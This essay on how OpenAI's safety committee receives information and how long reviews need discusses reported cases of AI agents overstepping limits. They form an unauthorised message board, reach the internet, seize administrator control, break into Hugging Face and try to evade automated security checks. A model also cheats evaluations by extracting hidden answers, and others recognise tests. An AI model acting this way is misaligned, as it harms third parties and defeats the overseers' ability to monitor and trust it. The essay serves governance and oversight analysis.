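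On a TED podcast in May 2024, Toner, who was on the board at the time, said that Altman had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, leaving them with almost no way to know how well those processes worked. Bret Taylor, who by then chaired the board, replied that an outside law firm had reviewed the events of November 2023 and concluded that concerns about product safety had not been behind Altman's dismissal. His reply did not address whether the board had been misinformed about safety processes, which could have happened whatever the reasons for the dismissal.

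Altman may have been mistaken about the three additions, but an honest mistake in a briefing does a board as much damage as a deliberate misstatement. Toner caught this one by asking for a document, and the directors learned about India by luck. A list of approvals that they could open themselves would have let them check both cases in a few minutes.

### The Hugging Face incident: who knew what, and when

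The SSC has formal powers that the 2022 directors lacked, but it still depends on other people for information. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran mostly on a research model that only a few employees used and that OpenAI never meant to release.

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August 2026. Most of the public chronology comes from that report, so it largely reflects the company's own account of what its staff knew. Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent investigation the same day, but they examined the models' behaviour, not the company's chain of command.

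| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file, which started an unauthorised message board | No sign that anyone noticed |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission | At about this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using the message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
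| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed an internal server | Responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control, and opened a security incident |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarted its cyberattack tests | Staff had fixed the flaws they knew about |
| 8 July | Agents regained internet access and set up a new message board | No sign that anyone noticed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | No sign that anyone noticed |
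| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its own data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate | Staff connected the agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role | The public learned of it |

The entry for 17 July records that OpenAI contacted another company as a possible victim, four days after OpenAI's agents had finished breaking into that company.

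The failure that matters most for a review body came earlier. One team had seen the message board and the internet access in late May, and responders identified the board again on 27 June. Yet according to OpenAI, on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the board existed or understand why it mattered. They therefore let the tests resume without taking into account the strongest reason not to, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

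OpenAI has not explained in any detail why something that responders had worked out on 27 June had not reached their leaders by 5 July. It wrote in August that it was still reviewing the processes involved.

The test was meant to find out how well the models could hack, OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards, and everyone believed the environment was sealed. Network scanning is roughly what one would expect from such a test. Letting the run continue was defensible if the staff on duty on 27 June knew nothing about the events of May. Had they known, the decision would have looked much worse, because agents had by then been ignoring their limits for a month.

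OpenAI accepts some of the blame. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a blog post published the same day it wrote that they "should have" done so.

How OpenAI classified the problem may be part of the explanation. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue. A security team that finds a hole asks whether it has closed it, and in early July the team had closed the ones it knew of. A specialist in misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, would have asked why the agents were looking for holes at all and whether they would look for more. Those questions lead much more naturally to keeping the tests off.

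Better monitoring would probably have helped. OpenAI estimates that the system it now uses to read models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is a bit generous, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make the monitor better at spotting this kind of behaviour. Companies also can't count on their agents to leave clear evidence. Metz and Stone reported for Bloomberg that METR and Redwood found the agents had tried to avoid automated security checks, although they had made less effort to hide from people.

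### What did the SSC know?

There is no public record of whether anyone told the SSC about any of this before 21 July. The first public sign of its involvement came three days after the disclosure, when an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company was reviewing the incident "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee" (Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). In the August report, OpenAI wrote that its investigation and fixes had gone through its established safety governance processes, and it described in general terms what the Safety Advisory Group and the SSC do. It did not say when either body first heard of the problem or what, if anything, either had asked for. Not For Private Gain has called on OpenAI to disclose how it kept the committee informed, and California's lawsuit over the incident (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face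 hack*) may eventually provide an answer.

The directors probably did not know about the message board before the attack, because the leaders who might have told them did not know either. It is less clear whether they knew about the server compromise of 5 July. OpenAI had opened a formal incident by then, and responders knew that their test agents' environment had produced an unauthorised user with lasting access. Someone could have told the SSC before the restart two days later. If someone did and the committee raised no objection, its judgment is in question, but if nobody did, the problem is how information reaches it. These problems need different fixes, so it matters that there is no date for when the committee learned of the compromise.

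OpenAI's published rules may not have required anyone to tell the committee about the incident. The Safety Advisory Group's review begins with a planned deployment, and it is debatable whether a research model on a test run counts as deployed. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework mainly covers models that outsiders use. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared the incident to a new aircraft that crashes on a test flight and lands on people who were never passengers. A committee that reviews models only shortly before launch will miss accidents that happen during earlier testing.

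### The staff who produce the evidence

Everything the SSC sees starts with the employees who run the tests. In August 2026, people argued publicly about whether one group of these employees, the Preparedness team, still existed. According to Constantin's account of the *Financial Times* report, the team's work had moved at the end of July to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biology and for cyberattacks, and nobody appeared to have lost a job.

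An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, saying that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI that improves itself, all of whom reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report.

Both accounts describe specialists who each handle one area, and they disagree mostly over whether those people still make up a team. In April 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson had already described preparedness work as spread across several teams, with governance under the Safety Advisory Group, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. OpenAI had also moved Aleksander Mądry out of the top preparedness job in July 2024, and Mądry's successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left it by the following April. When OpenAI reorganised its safety staff in July 2026, Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde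 yeni sarsıntı* reported that the post of head of preparedness would remain.

Whether anybody puts the separate findings together matters more to the SSC than the name of the team. Specialists may write better reports on their own subjects, but some dangers only show up in combination. A model that is fairly good at cyberattacks and very good at speeding up AI research could be more worrying than either report alone would suggest. OpenAI describes Jain as the person who sees all the areas. If only one manager brings the evidence together, that manager's mistakes and blind spots will pass into everything that the Safety Advisory Group and the directors read.

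Staff also have to be willing to report bad news. In early October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR. On 8 October they published a letter to the SSC, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). They warned that the firings, and how OpenAI had talked about them, had made former colleagues afraid to speak up. Korbak believed the real reason for the firings was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

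OpenAI replied that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included continuing to work with outside researchers and preserving people's ability to monitor models.

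Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published what the researchers allegedly did. A company needs to be able to fire people who leak secrets. But even if every firing was justified, the firings could reduce the information that reaches the SSC, because remaining employees who are unsure what they may share will probably share less than the rules allow.

### What would help

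The easiest improvement would be for directors to talk regularly to the people who run the tests, without their managers in the room. The SSC can already question safety staff, but it matters more that it hears from employees whom nobody selected for the meeting. An engineer from the team that noticed the internet access in May might have mentioned it if a director had asked what had surprised them lately. Some employees would use the meetings to reargue decisions they had lost, and directors would sometimes take one person's hunch too seriously. Both drawbacks seem tolerable, because the committee would otherwise have to wait for the managers' account.

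Directors could also ask for a sample of the raw results. Someone who does not report to the testers could pick 20 transcripts at random from each important test, including the failures, and explain what the model did, since few directors could follow a long hacking transcript unaided. Even a small sample from ExploitGym would have had a fair chance of revealing the cheating. Every briefing should also include the full capability and safeguards reports, with any dissent attached, much as Anthropic's 2025 policy provided.

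OpenAI has already agreed to give some outsiders this kind of material. In November 2026 it signed up four assessors (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) to work inside the company. ITPro reported that they can receive unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, and can talk to the researchers responsible. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a follow-up assessment in early 2027 that would include information on how test results affect release decisions, which is very close to the SSC's own problem. If the SSC received the assessors' unredacted findings directly, directors would have a second source, one that management had not written.

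They would still have gaps. The commentator thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the assessors cannot access Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system, and can talk only to certain staff. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, giving Hugging Face as an example, but the agreed first phase covers one large training run instead. An assessor working under those terms might easily have missed the conversation in May.

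The change most likely to have made a difference in 2026 is a rule that staff must report certain events to the SSC within a day, even if they seem minor. The list could be short: a model reaches the internet without permission, an agent gains administrator-level control of a company system, or a model affects another organisation. The rule should also cover any decision to restart the activity, because the committee can still prevent harm at that point.

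Such a rule works because a tired engineer does not have to decide whether something is significant. On 26 May nobody needed to understand the message board to see that an agent was on the internet when it should not have been. California's attorney general counts about 80 known incidents at OpenAI, and a committee could read a page on each, so false alarms are unlikely to overwhelm directors. If the number grew much larger, directors ought to know about the increase.

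OpenAI is already writing part of this rule. Its planned procedure for misaligned models will set out which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. These are improvements, and in a fast-moving attack they matter more than anything a board could do. But the outline OpenAI published in August does not include a duty to inform the SSC. With that duty in place, someone would have had to explain the 5 July server compromise to the directors before the tests resumed on 7 July, and a director could have asked what the agents had been doing on the server.

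## How much can a committee assess in 90 days, or in the days before a release?

A committee with 90 days can learn what safety rules a company has, who enforces them, and how staff applied them in a sample of past cases. It will struggle to learn whether the rules work reliably, because a company may release only a few models in that time. A review before a release can be far shorter. People who tested OpenAI's models in 2024 and 2025 described having about a week or less. That is long enough to run tests that staff have already prepared, but it leaves little time to investigate unexpected results.

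### The calendar of OpenAI's first review

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024, so the 90 days ended on 26 August. OpenAI published its update three weeks later, on 16 September. The full board had to review the recommendations before publication, which presumably took up much of that time.

The committee's membership changed during the review. OpenAI announced Paul Nakasone's arrival three weeks in, and Zico Kolter joined the board in August, according to TIME, when less than four weeks of the review remained. Both had to learn the company's procedures while judging them.

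The committee also reviewed the launch of o1 that summer. OpenAI did not date this work in its September update, so some of it may have taken place after 26 August. Reviewing a live launch let the directors see the procedures in use, but it was only one launch, and everyone involved probably knew that directors were watching.

### What takes weeks and what takes months

The time a review needs depends on the question the reviewers have to answer. The times below are rough and assume that the reviewers get the records they ask for.

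| Question | What a reviewer does | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does a rule exist, and who is responsible for it? | Reads the policy and finds the person it names | Days or weeks |
| Who can stop a release? | Reads the resolutions and contracts, then asks the people concerned | Days or weeks |
| Did staff follow the rule in past launches? | Opens the records of a sample of launches | Weeks |
| Does a safeguard work consistently? | Tests it repeatedly over a period | Six months or more |
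| Has a repair lasted? | Tests again afterwards, preferably during a rushed launch | Six months or more after the repair |
| Do staff report problems freely? | Interviews staff in confidence, then does so again later | Checks once or twice a year |

Questions that can be answered quickly can still be valuable. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete in 2025 that even inside the company, "I could never really tell what we had promised", or whether anyone had done it. A board can't oversee much without a list of every safety promise the company has made, the person responsible for each, and the evidence that it was kept. Compiling that list is clerical work, and three months is ample time to do it.

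In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues describe what they expect outside audits of different lengths to detect. An audit of a few weeks can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its paperwork, but not gaps between the paperwork and what staff do. An audit of several months, with interviews and internal records, can find those gaps in the areas it samples, along with sloppy work and selective use of favourable test results. It would still miss problems in areas it did not sample and any long-running concealment. Brundage and colleagues think catching most corner-cutting takes a multiyear engagement.

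These lengths are expert judgments, and as far as is known, nobody has tested them by auditing the same AI company for three weeks and then for a year. They also apply to outside auditors, who may spend weeks negotiating for documents that a director can demand. A well-run 90-day review by directors could therefore go deeper than an outside audit of the same length.

Whether staff speak up is the hardest question to answer quickly. In May 2024 OpenAI faced criticism for asking departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. TIME reported that OpenAI later said it had never enforced these terms and would remove them. A reviewer could confirm in an afternoon that the terms were gone from the exit paperwork. But employees decide whether to speak up partly by watching what happens to colleagues who do, and there may be no such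 case in a given 90 days. Brundage and colleagues suggest assessing safety culture in depth once or twice a year.

### Reports on one date and reports on a period

Accountants have dealt with a similar problem for decades. When a company handles another firm's payroll, for instance, an auditor can write a type 1 or type 2 report on the payroll company's controls. The two types differ in the same way as they do in SOC 2 security audits.

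Under the international standard, which appears in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2022), a type 2 report ordinarily covers at least six months. Auditors who choose a shorter period may explain why in the report. Cloud Security Alliance's *What is SOC 1?* (2025) puts the usual range for the American version at six to 12 months. Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, lets a customer's auditor use a type 1 report only to understand the company, but the auditor can also use a type 2 report to help respond to risks.

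The tests are simple. An auditor might take a sample of employees who left during the period and check that the company revoked their access to its systems. An AI company's auditor could do the same for people who moved off the team that handles a model's weights, the files needed to copy it.

The standard makes an exception for automated controls. If software applies a control the same way every time, checking it once may be enough, provided the auditor also checks who can change the software. Suppose OpenAI's systems blocked a launch until the Safety Advisory Group had recorded its recommendation. A 90-day review could test that block quite thoroughly. If the launch depended instead on a manager remembering to wait, reviewers would have to check what managers did over many launches.

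Some controls leave no record to inspect later, and under the standard, auditors should test these at various times during the period. A debate within the Safety Advisory Group could be such a control if the minutes contain only its conclusion. An assessor would then have to attend several meetings to find out whether members really challenged the evidence.

By these standards, the SSC's first review was long enough for a good type 1 report but too short for an ordinary type 2. The comparison probably makes short reviews of AI companies look better than they are, because a payroll firm may run the same control thousands of times in six months, while an AI company launches a handful of models, each different from the last.

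### The odds of seeing a failure

When a review covers only a few releases, it can easily miss an occasional failure. Suppose each release independently has a 10% chance that staff skip a required safety step, and three releases fall within a 90-day review. The chance that staff follow the procedure in all three is 0.9³, or about 73%, so the reviewers have only a 27% chance of seeing any failure. For a 95% chance they need 29 releases, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. At three releases every 90 days, this takes 870 days, or more than two years.

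| How often the procedure fails | Chance of seeing a failure in three releases | Releases needed for a 95% chance | Time at three releases per 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One release in 2 | 88% | 5 | 5 months |
| One in 5 | 49% | 14 | 14 months |
| One in 10 | 27% | 29 | 2.4 years |
| One in 50 | 6% | 149 | 12 years |

A review of three releases will probably expose a procedure that staff ignore half the time, but it will probably miss occasional lapses in one that they usually follow. Finding no failures also rules out very little, because a procedure that fails in 63% of releases would still be followed in three in a row about one time in 20.

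The calculation assumes reviewers recognise every failure they see. If they notice only half, a failure rate of 1 in 10 looks like 1 in 20, and they need to examine 59 releases instead of 29. It also assumes staff behave normally during the review, though people tend to follow procedures more carefully when directors are asking about them.

The weakest assumption is that releases fail independently. Failures are likely to cluster, because the same deadline or staff shortage can affect every release in a season. In the extreme case, where all three releases in a quarter succeed or fail together, the reviewers' chance of seeing a failure drops from 27% to 10%.

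Reviewers can avoid most of the wait by examining past releases. If the company has good records of 26 earlier launches under the same procedure, reviewers can open those and the files for the three new launches, 29 in all, within the 90 days. They may not need to open every file. If staff skipped the step in three of 30 past launches, a random sample of 19 files has a 96% chance of including at least one of the three.

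They could also pick the launches most likely to have gone wrong, such as those where executives moved the date forward. If half of all rushed launches involve a skipped step, checking the files of five rushed launches gives a 97% chance of finding at least one. Under the accounting standard, auditors may pick cases this way but may not draw conclusions from them about the rest. Finding skipped steps in all five would show that the procedure fails under pressure, but not how often it fails in general.

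The SSC could not use this shortcut much in 2024. OpenAI had adopted the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and a July 2024 *Washington Post* article, reprinted in the Sun Journal, described GPT-4o as the company's first big chance to apply it. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so the committee had one important case to review. By late 2026 OpenAI had released many more models, and a committee starting now could learn much more about past practice in the same 90 days.

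However, a committee can't use old records to judge whether a newly fixed procedure works. If OpenAI fixed a procedure on day 60 of a review, there would be about one release before day 90, and all earlier records would describe the old procedure.

### Testing in the last days before a launch

The *Post* reported that OpenAI tested GPT-4o for catastrophic risks in a single week, despite complaints from employees. The company's leaders had set a May launch date, and staff felt pressure to finish the new tests in time. One of the paper's three anonymous sources said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe.

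An employee from the team that ran the tests gave the *Post* a milder account, saying that a week had been enough to finish them but that the timing had been "squeezed". The team had rehearsed for weeks and had booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also agreed with senior leaders that if a result was alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of the model that the team had already tested. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

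The fallback plan was sensible, because people are more likely to stop a launch when they have something else to launch. But the team also had to warn the Safety Advisory Group that the group would have limited time to analyse the results. The schedule therefore left both the testers and the reviewers short of time, and the reviewers have to decide whether an odd result matters.

OpenAI's promise of more time does not seem to have lasted long. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had cut safety testing from months to days. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reported that testers had six months with GPT-4 and only days with o3. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) added that testers had found some of GPT-4's worrying abilities only after two months. One person testing o3 said, "We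 had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important."

Other outlets repeated these claims, including Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), but all the reports rely on one newspaper's mostly anonymous sources. OpenAI replied that automation had made testing faster and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This is partly convincing, because some of the two months spent testing GPT-4 must have gone into inventing methods that testers could reuse on o3. But automation mostly speeds up existing tests, and a model with new abilities may need new ones.

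The *Financial Times* also raised the problem that OpenAI sometimes tested an earlier version of a model than the one it released. OpenAI's o1 system card confirms that outside testers and the staff who tested for catastrophic risks worked on a nearly final version of o1. OpenAI decided that their results still applied because later training had made only small improvements, such as following instructions better. That judgment was reasonable for o1, but a committee should check such judgments each time, since a company short of time will be tempted to call any change small.

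The outside evaluator METR had about ten days to test o1-preview and o1-mini. The models improved a lot after small changes to their supporting software, and many of their remaining failures looked fixable. METR found that they did no better than the best public model it had tested, but it could not confidently put an upper limit on their abilities. This is a serious gap, because a committee needs to know whether a model could cross a capability threshold with more help than it got during testing.

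METR got access to an earlier version of GPT-4.5 a week before release. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR tested o3 only with simple supporting software and expected that more effort would raise the model's scores. OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group still had to reach a decision, and it found that o3 had reached no High threshold, according to the system card. METR got longer access to GPT-5, four weeks before its release in August 2025, but did not assess that model's alignment or the risk of people misusing it.

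There is no good public figure for how long pre-release review takes in 2026. METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol does not give the length of its access, and OpenAI does not appear to publish how many days the Safety Advisory Group or the SSC has with the final results. The figure is also harder to define now that companies test models throughout development, which Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes as a shift away from relying on one final assessment. The change is mostly welcome because problems found during training are easier to fix, but directors could still receive months of evidence two days before the launch.

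The Hugging Face investigation suggests that close examination takes weeks. METR and Redwood Research published their findings a little over five weeks after OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, and they covered only the models' behaviour in a single incident. No committee could look that closely at every release, so most pre-release reviews will have to rely on tests and safeguards that someone has already examined properly.

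### The case for short deadlines

A 90-day deadline can still be reasonable, because some gaps are obvious and a company should fix them at once. The SSC did not need to observe 29 releases to see that Altman should not sit on the committee overseeing his own company. At three releases every 90 days, a company that waited a year for a fuller review would launch about 12 models with those gaps still in place.

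A deadline also makes it harder to stall. Managers can answer any criticism of an open-ended review by saying that the work continues. OpenAI had announced when its review would end, so people would have noticed if it had published nothing by October. Long reviews also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks, and OpenAI would have changed greatly during a two-year study begun in May 2024.

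A short first review can reasonably leave questions open if it states its limits and a longer review follows. Accountants already do this in type 1 reports, where the auditor must state that they did not test whether the controls worked and give no opinion on it. OpenAI's 2024 review did not really meet these conditions. The September update did not list what the committee had left untested or set a date for testing it. The directors receive regular briefings from managers, but these are a poor substitute for such a test.

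A second review could have been modest. A review of the six months after the September update would have ended in March 2025, shortly before the complaints about o3. Reviewers could have counted the days between the start of testing and the launch decision for each model to check whether OpenAI was keeping its promise of more testing time. If the number was falling, the SSC would have known before the testers went to a newspaper.

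Follow-up can also expose weak reasoning that people missed at first. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk from its models automating AI research was low, based partly on a survey about how people used them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Among other problems, the survey's sample was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. A careful reader needs a few days to find faults like these, and may not have that long in the week of a launch.

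A promised second review may never happen, while the company goes on citing the first. The simplest protection is for the board to schedule and fund both at the start, so that managers would have to cancel the second one openly.

### Access and staff

How much work a committee can do in 90 days depends on how many people it has and how much time each of them gives. Four part-time directors who each gave one day a week would put in 52 days of work over 13 weeks, while five full-time auditors would put in 325. Complaints about short reviews often confuse a lack of time with a lack of staff or access.

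Outside audits are inexpensive for a frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues very loosely estimate that an audit lasting several weeks to a few months would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and a deeper one lasting several months would cost $1 million or more. Ongoing audits with the deepest access could cost several million dollars a year.

Limited access constrains outside evaluators more than it does directors. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for writing software, it relied partly on OpenAI's assertions about matters such as the model's training. More weeks with the model would not have let METR check those assertions, because the evidence was in OpenAI's training records. The SSC, by contrast, can demand the records but has few people to read them.

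A model can also make test results unreliable by cheating. METR (2026) could not reliably measure the abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, even with generous access that included its raw reasoning and a version without the usual restrictions. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup, for example by extracting hidden code that described the expected answer.

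METR tried to estimate the length of software task that the model could complete in half its attempts, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Counting attempts in which the model cheated as failures gave about 11 hours, counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and excluding them gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400. More time might have allowed METR to repair the tasks, but rerunning the same ones would not have settled the question. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement, and it relied partly on other test scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

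Other models recognise that they are being tested. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a LessWrong essay, criticises Anthropic for treating this as a minor matter when it kept Apollo Research from getting meaningful results from Claude Opus 4.6. The essay is right that this deserved more attention. When a test result is missing, a committee should ask whether the testers ran out of time or the model recognised the test, because only a shortage of time is a reason to delay the launch by a week.

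Even a good test's results may not hold in ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the exact settings of the test. METR expects a related problem to grow, in which a model seems well behaved because it has learned to avoid detection. METR took some comfort from the fact that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice, and would worry more about a later model that seemed better behaved. It thinks no traditional pre-release test could settle whether such a model was hiding misbehavior, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

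The right remedy therefore depends on whether the committee lacks staff, expertise or time. To review old launch records, the SSC mainly needs more staff, and a few full-time auditors could probably get through them in a month. To assess a model that cheats, it needs people who can design better tests. It has to wait only to find out whether a repair has lasted, and it can schedule that check on the day the company makes the repair.

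## What have the committees told the public so far?

Safety review committees have published almost nothing in their own words. The main public account of what OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has done is a short summary the company wrote in 2024. Anthropic has disclosed more, including that it broke some of its own rules, but its reports also come from the company, not from the directors who oversee it. The fullest reports by reviewers themselves date from 2017 and 2018, when an outside panel examined DeepMind's work with British hospitals.

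### OpenAI's update of September 2024

The public account of the SSC's 90-day review of OpenAI's procedures is fewer than 1,000 words long. OpenAI published it under its own byline on 16 September 2024, as a summary of the recommendations it was adopting. If the committee wrote a report for the full board, it remains private.

The recommendations come under five headings: independent governance for safety and security, stronger security, more openness about safety work, more work with outside organisations, and a single safety framework for developing and monitoring models. OpenAI called these "five key areas", so it is unclear how many recommendations the committee made in each. The text under the headings also mixes what OpenAI had decided, what it hoped to do and what it was already doing.

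| Area | Decisions | Intentions | Existing or past work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent governance | The SSC becomes an independent committee with four named members; it and the full board can delay a release; company leaders brief it on major releases | Regular contact between the SSC and safety staff | The SSC and the board had reviewed the safety assessment of o1 |
| Security | None stated | Restrict staff access to information further; add round-the-clock security staff; consider an industry body for sharing news of threats | Continuing investment in security |
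| Openness | None stated | Look for more ways to explain safety work | System cards, including those for GPT-4o and o1-preview |
| Outside organisations | None stated | Explore more independent testing; lead a push for industry standards | A project with Los Alamos National Laboratory; agreements with the US and UK AI safety institutes |
| Single framework | OpenAI will write an integrated framework, which the SSC will approve | Adapt the framework as models become more capable | A reorganisation of the research, safety and policy teams |

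Deciding which statements are firm decisions takes some judgment. For example, OpenAI wrote that it was "pursuing" extra security staff, which could mean that someone had already approved the budget. But on any reasonable reading, nearly all the firm decisions are about the committee itself: who sits on it, what it is briefed on and what it can delay. The new framework is the main exception, and OpenAI gave no date for it.

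The intentions are worded so loosely that they are hard to break. A company could keep a promise to "explore more opportunities for independent testing" by holding one meeting about it. OpenAI also said it was "carefully evaluating" the idea of the industry body, an Information Sharing and Analysis Center through which AI companies would warn each other about attacks. It could drop the idea without contradicting that statement.

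Much of the existing work was worth doing, including the agreements with the two government institutes, which gave outside experts a way to study OpenAI's models. But OpenAI presented that work in a list of recommendations without saying whether the committee had asked for it, approved of it or only heard about it. A reader could easily credit the review with projects that would have gone ahead anyway.

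OpenAI mentioned the SSC's review of o1 but not what the committee had concluded. The company had released a preview of o1 four days earlier, so the committee presumably had no remaining objections. OpenAI did not say whether the committee had asked for changes before the release, which would have been much more interesting than its conclusion.

### What OpenAI left out

The most important omission is any finding, meaning a statement of what was wrong, by what standard and on what evidence. OpenAI planned to divide up its internal information more strictly, which suggests that too many employees could see too much. But the committee might have discovered employees opening files they weren't supposed to read, which would be a security failure, or it might only have thought that a growing company needs tighter access controls, which is a routine precaution.

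OpenAI's most consequential change was to leave its chief executive, Sam Altman, off the new list of members. Even then, it did not acknowledge that having him on the committee had been a problem, or explain whether his presence had affected any decision.

OpenAI gave no evidence for any of the recommendations. It did not disclose how many employees the committee had interviewed, which records it had reviewed or how many past launches it had checked. It also did not rank the problems by severity, so it spent more words on a possible industry body than on extra security staff, although a shortage of people watching for intruders at night seems much more urgent.

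None of the planned work has a deadline. OpenAI named only the committee's four members, and no manager is responsible for carrying out the work. Outsiders therefore can't show that a task is overdue or know whom to ask about the delay.

There is no sign of disagreement either, although the committee that began the review included Altman, several of his employees and directors with quite different backgrounds. They may have agreed on everything. OpenAI wrote that it was adopting the recommendations it was sharing. This could mean that the board rejected none, or that the company published only those the board accepted, which is all it had promised to do in May.

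It is sometimes unclear who is speaking. In the passage on security, OpenAI wrote that as part of the committee's review "we identified additional opportunities" for companies to share information. "We" could mean the committee, which would make this a result of the review, or the managers, in which case the idea was their own and the committee's role in it is unknown.

OpenAI had some good reasons to withhold details. A detailed list of security weaknesses would help attackers, and directors may speak less freely if they expect their arguments to be made public. But these reasons don't explain most of the omissions. Publishing the deadline for a safety framework, or the name of the executive in charge of it, wouldn't help a hacker. The update was adequate as an announcement of a new committee structure, but it gave readers very little information about the 90-day review.

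### The SSC's public record since 2024

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, made the next substantial public comments in an interview just after the restructuring. In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, O'Brien (2025) reported that Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings.

Kolter's one useful disclosure was that the agreements with California and Delaware largely confirmed powers the committee already had. The agreements therefore did more to make those powers harder to take away than to expand them.

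Confidentiality makes sense for the details of a particular model, since managers might be less frank with directors if every doubt became public. It is a weak reason to withhold the number of times a committee has asked for a delay. In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that OpenAI's committee had made two formal requests for delay, and the disclosure has done no apparent harm to the committee's work. The public still does not know which models were involved, what worried the directors, or what OpenAI changed before release.

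Since then, others have mostly spoken for the committee. OpenAI described the SSC's role in the Hugging Face investigation and publicly answered the letter that the three fired researchers had addressed to the SSC.

The OpenAI Foundation published comments from a new member, Paul Christiano, when he joined in September 2026. He called the committee's responsibility "more important and more challenging than ever". The foundation added that its governance is stronger with people who are ready to challenge prevailing assumptions, but gave no example of the committee having done so. Christiano wrote much more frankly about the dangers of AI in a personal statement published at the time, but he had only just joined, so it doesn't show what the committee had been doing.

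OpenAI publishes plenty about safety in general, but none of the nine items listed on its *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November 2026 was a statement by the SSC. They included updates on particular models, protections for teenagers and a tool for stopping AI workloads. The company has also become more open about its failures. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the restructuring's first year, OpenAI disclosed several other safety incidents after the Hugging Face attack. But it has not said what the directors did with such information.

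This makes the restructuring agreements hard to check. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI's compliance with 20 of its commitments. It rated OpenAI "compliant" on only five. On eight others, including the SSC's contractual right of approval, it presumed compliance because nothing public showed otherwise. One of the five was the committee's power to halt a release, for which the group relied on Kolter's testimony. Without Musk's lawsuit, the group would probably have had to presume compliance there too.

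### The missing annual report

The agreements require OpenAI to publish, at least once a year, a report demonstrating progress towards its mission. The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, so the first report was due about late October 2026. Not For Private Gain found none in early September, and a search on 6 December 2026 found none either.

That looks like a missed deadline, but it isn't certain. "At least annually" doesn't specify a date, and OpenAI could argue that a report on its first year has to be written after the year ends, as company accounts are. That argument would excuse a delay of a few months, but not a delay into the summer of 2027.

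The requirement matters partly because Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, by default requires a public benefit corporation only to give its shareholders a statement every two years. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* describes an annual report to shareholders and the public as a general duty of these corporations, but OpenAI's duty to report to both groups each year comes from its promises to the attorneys general.

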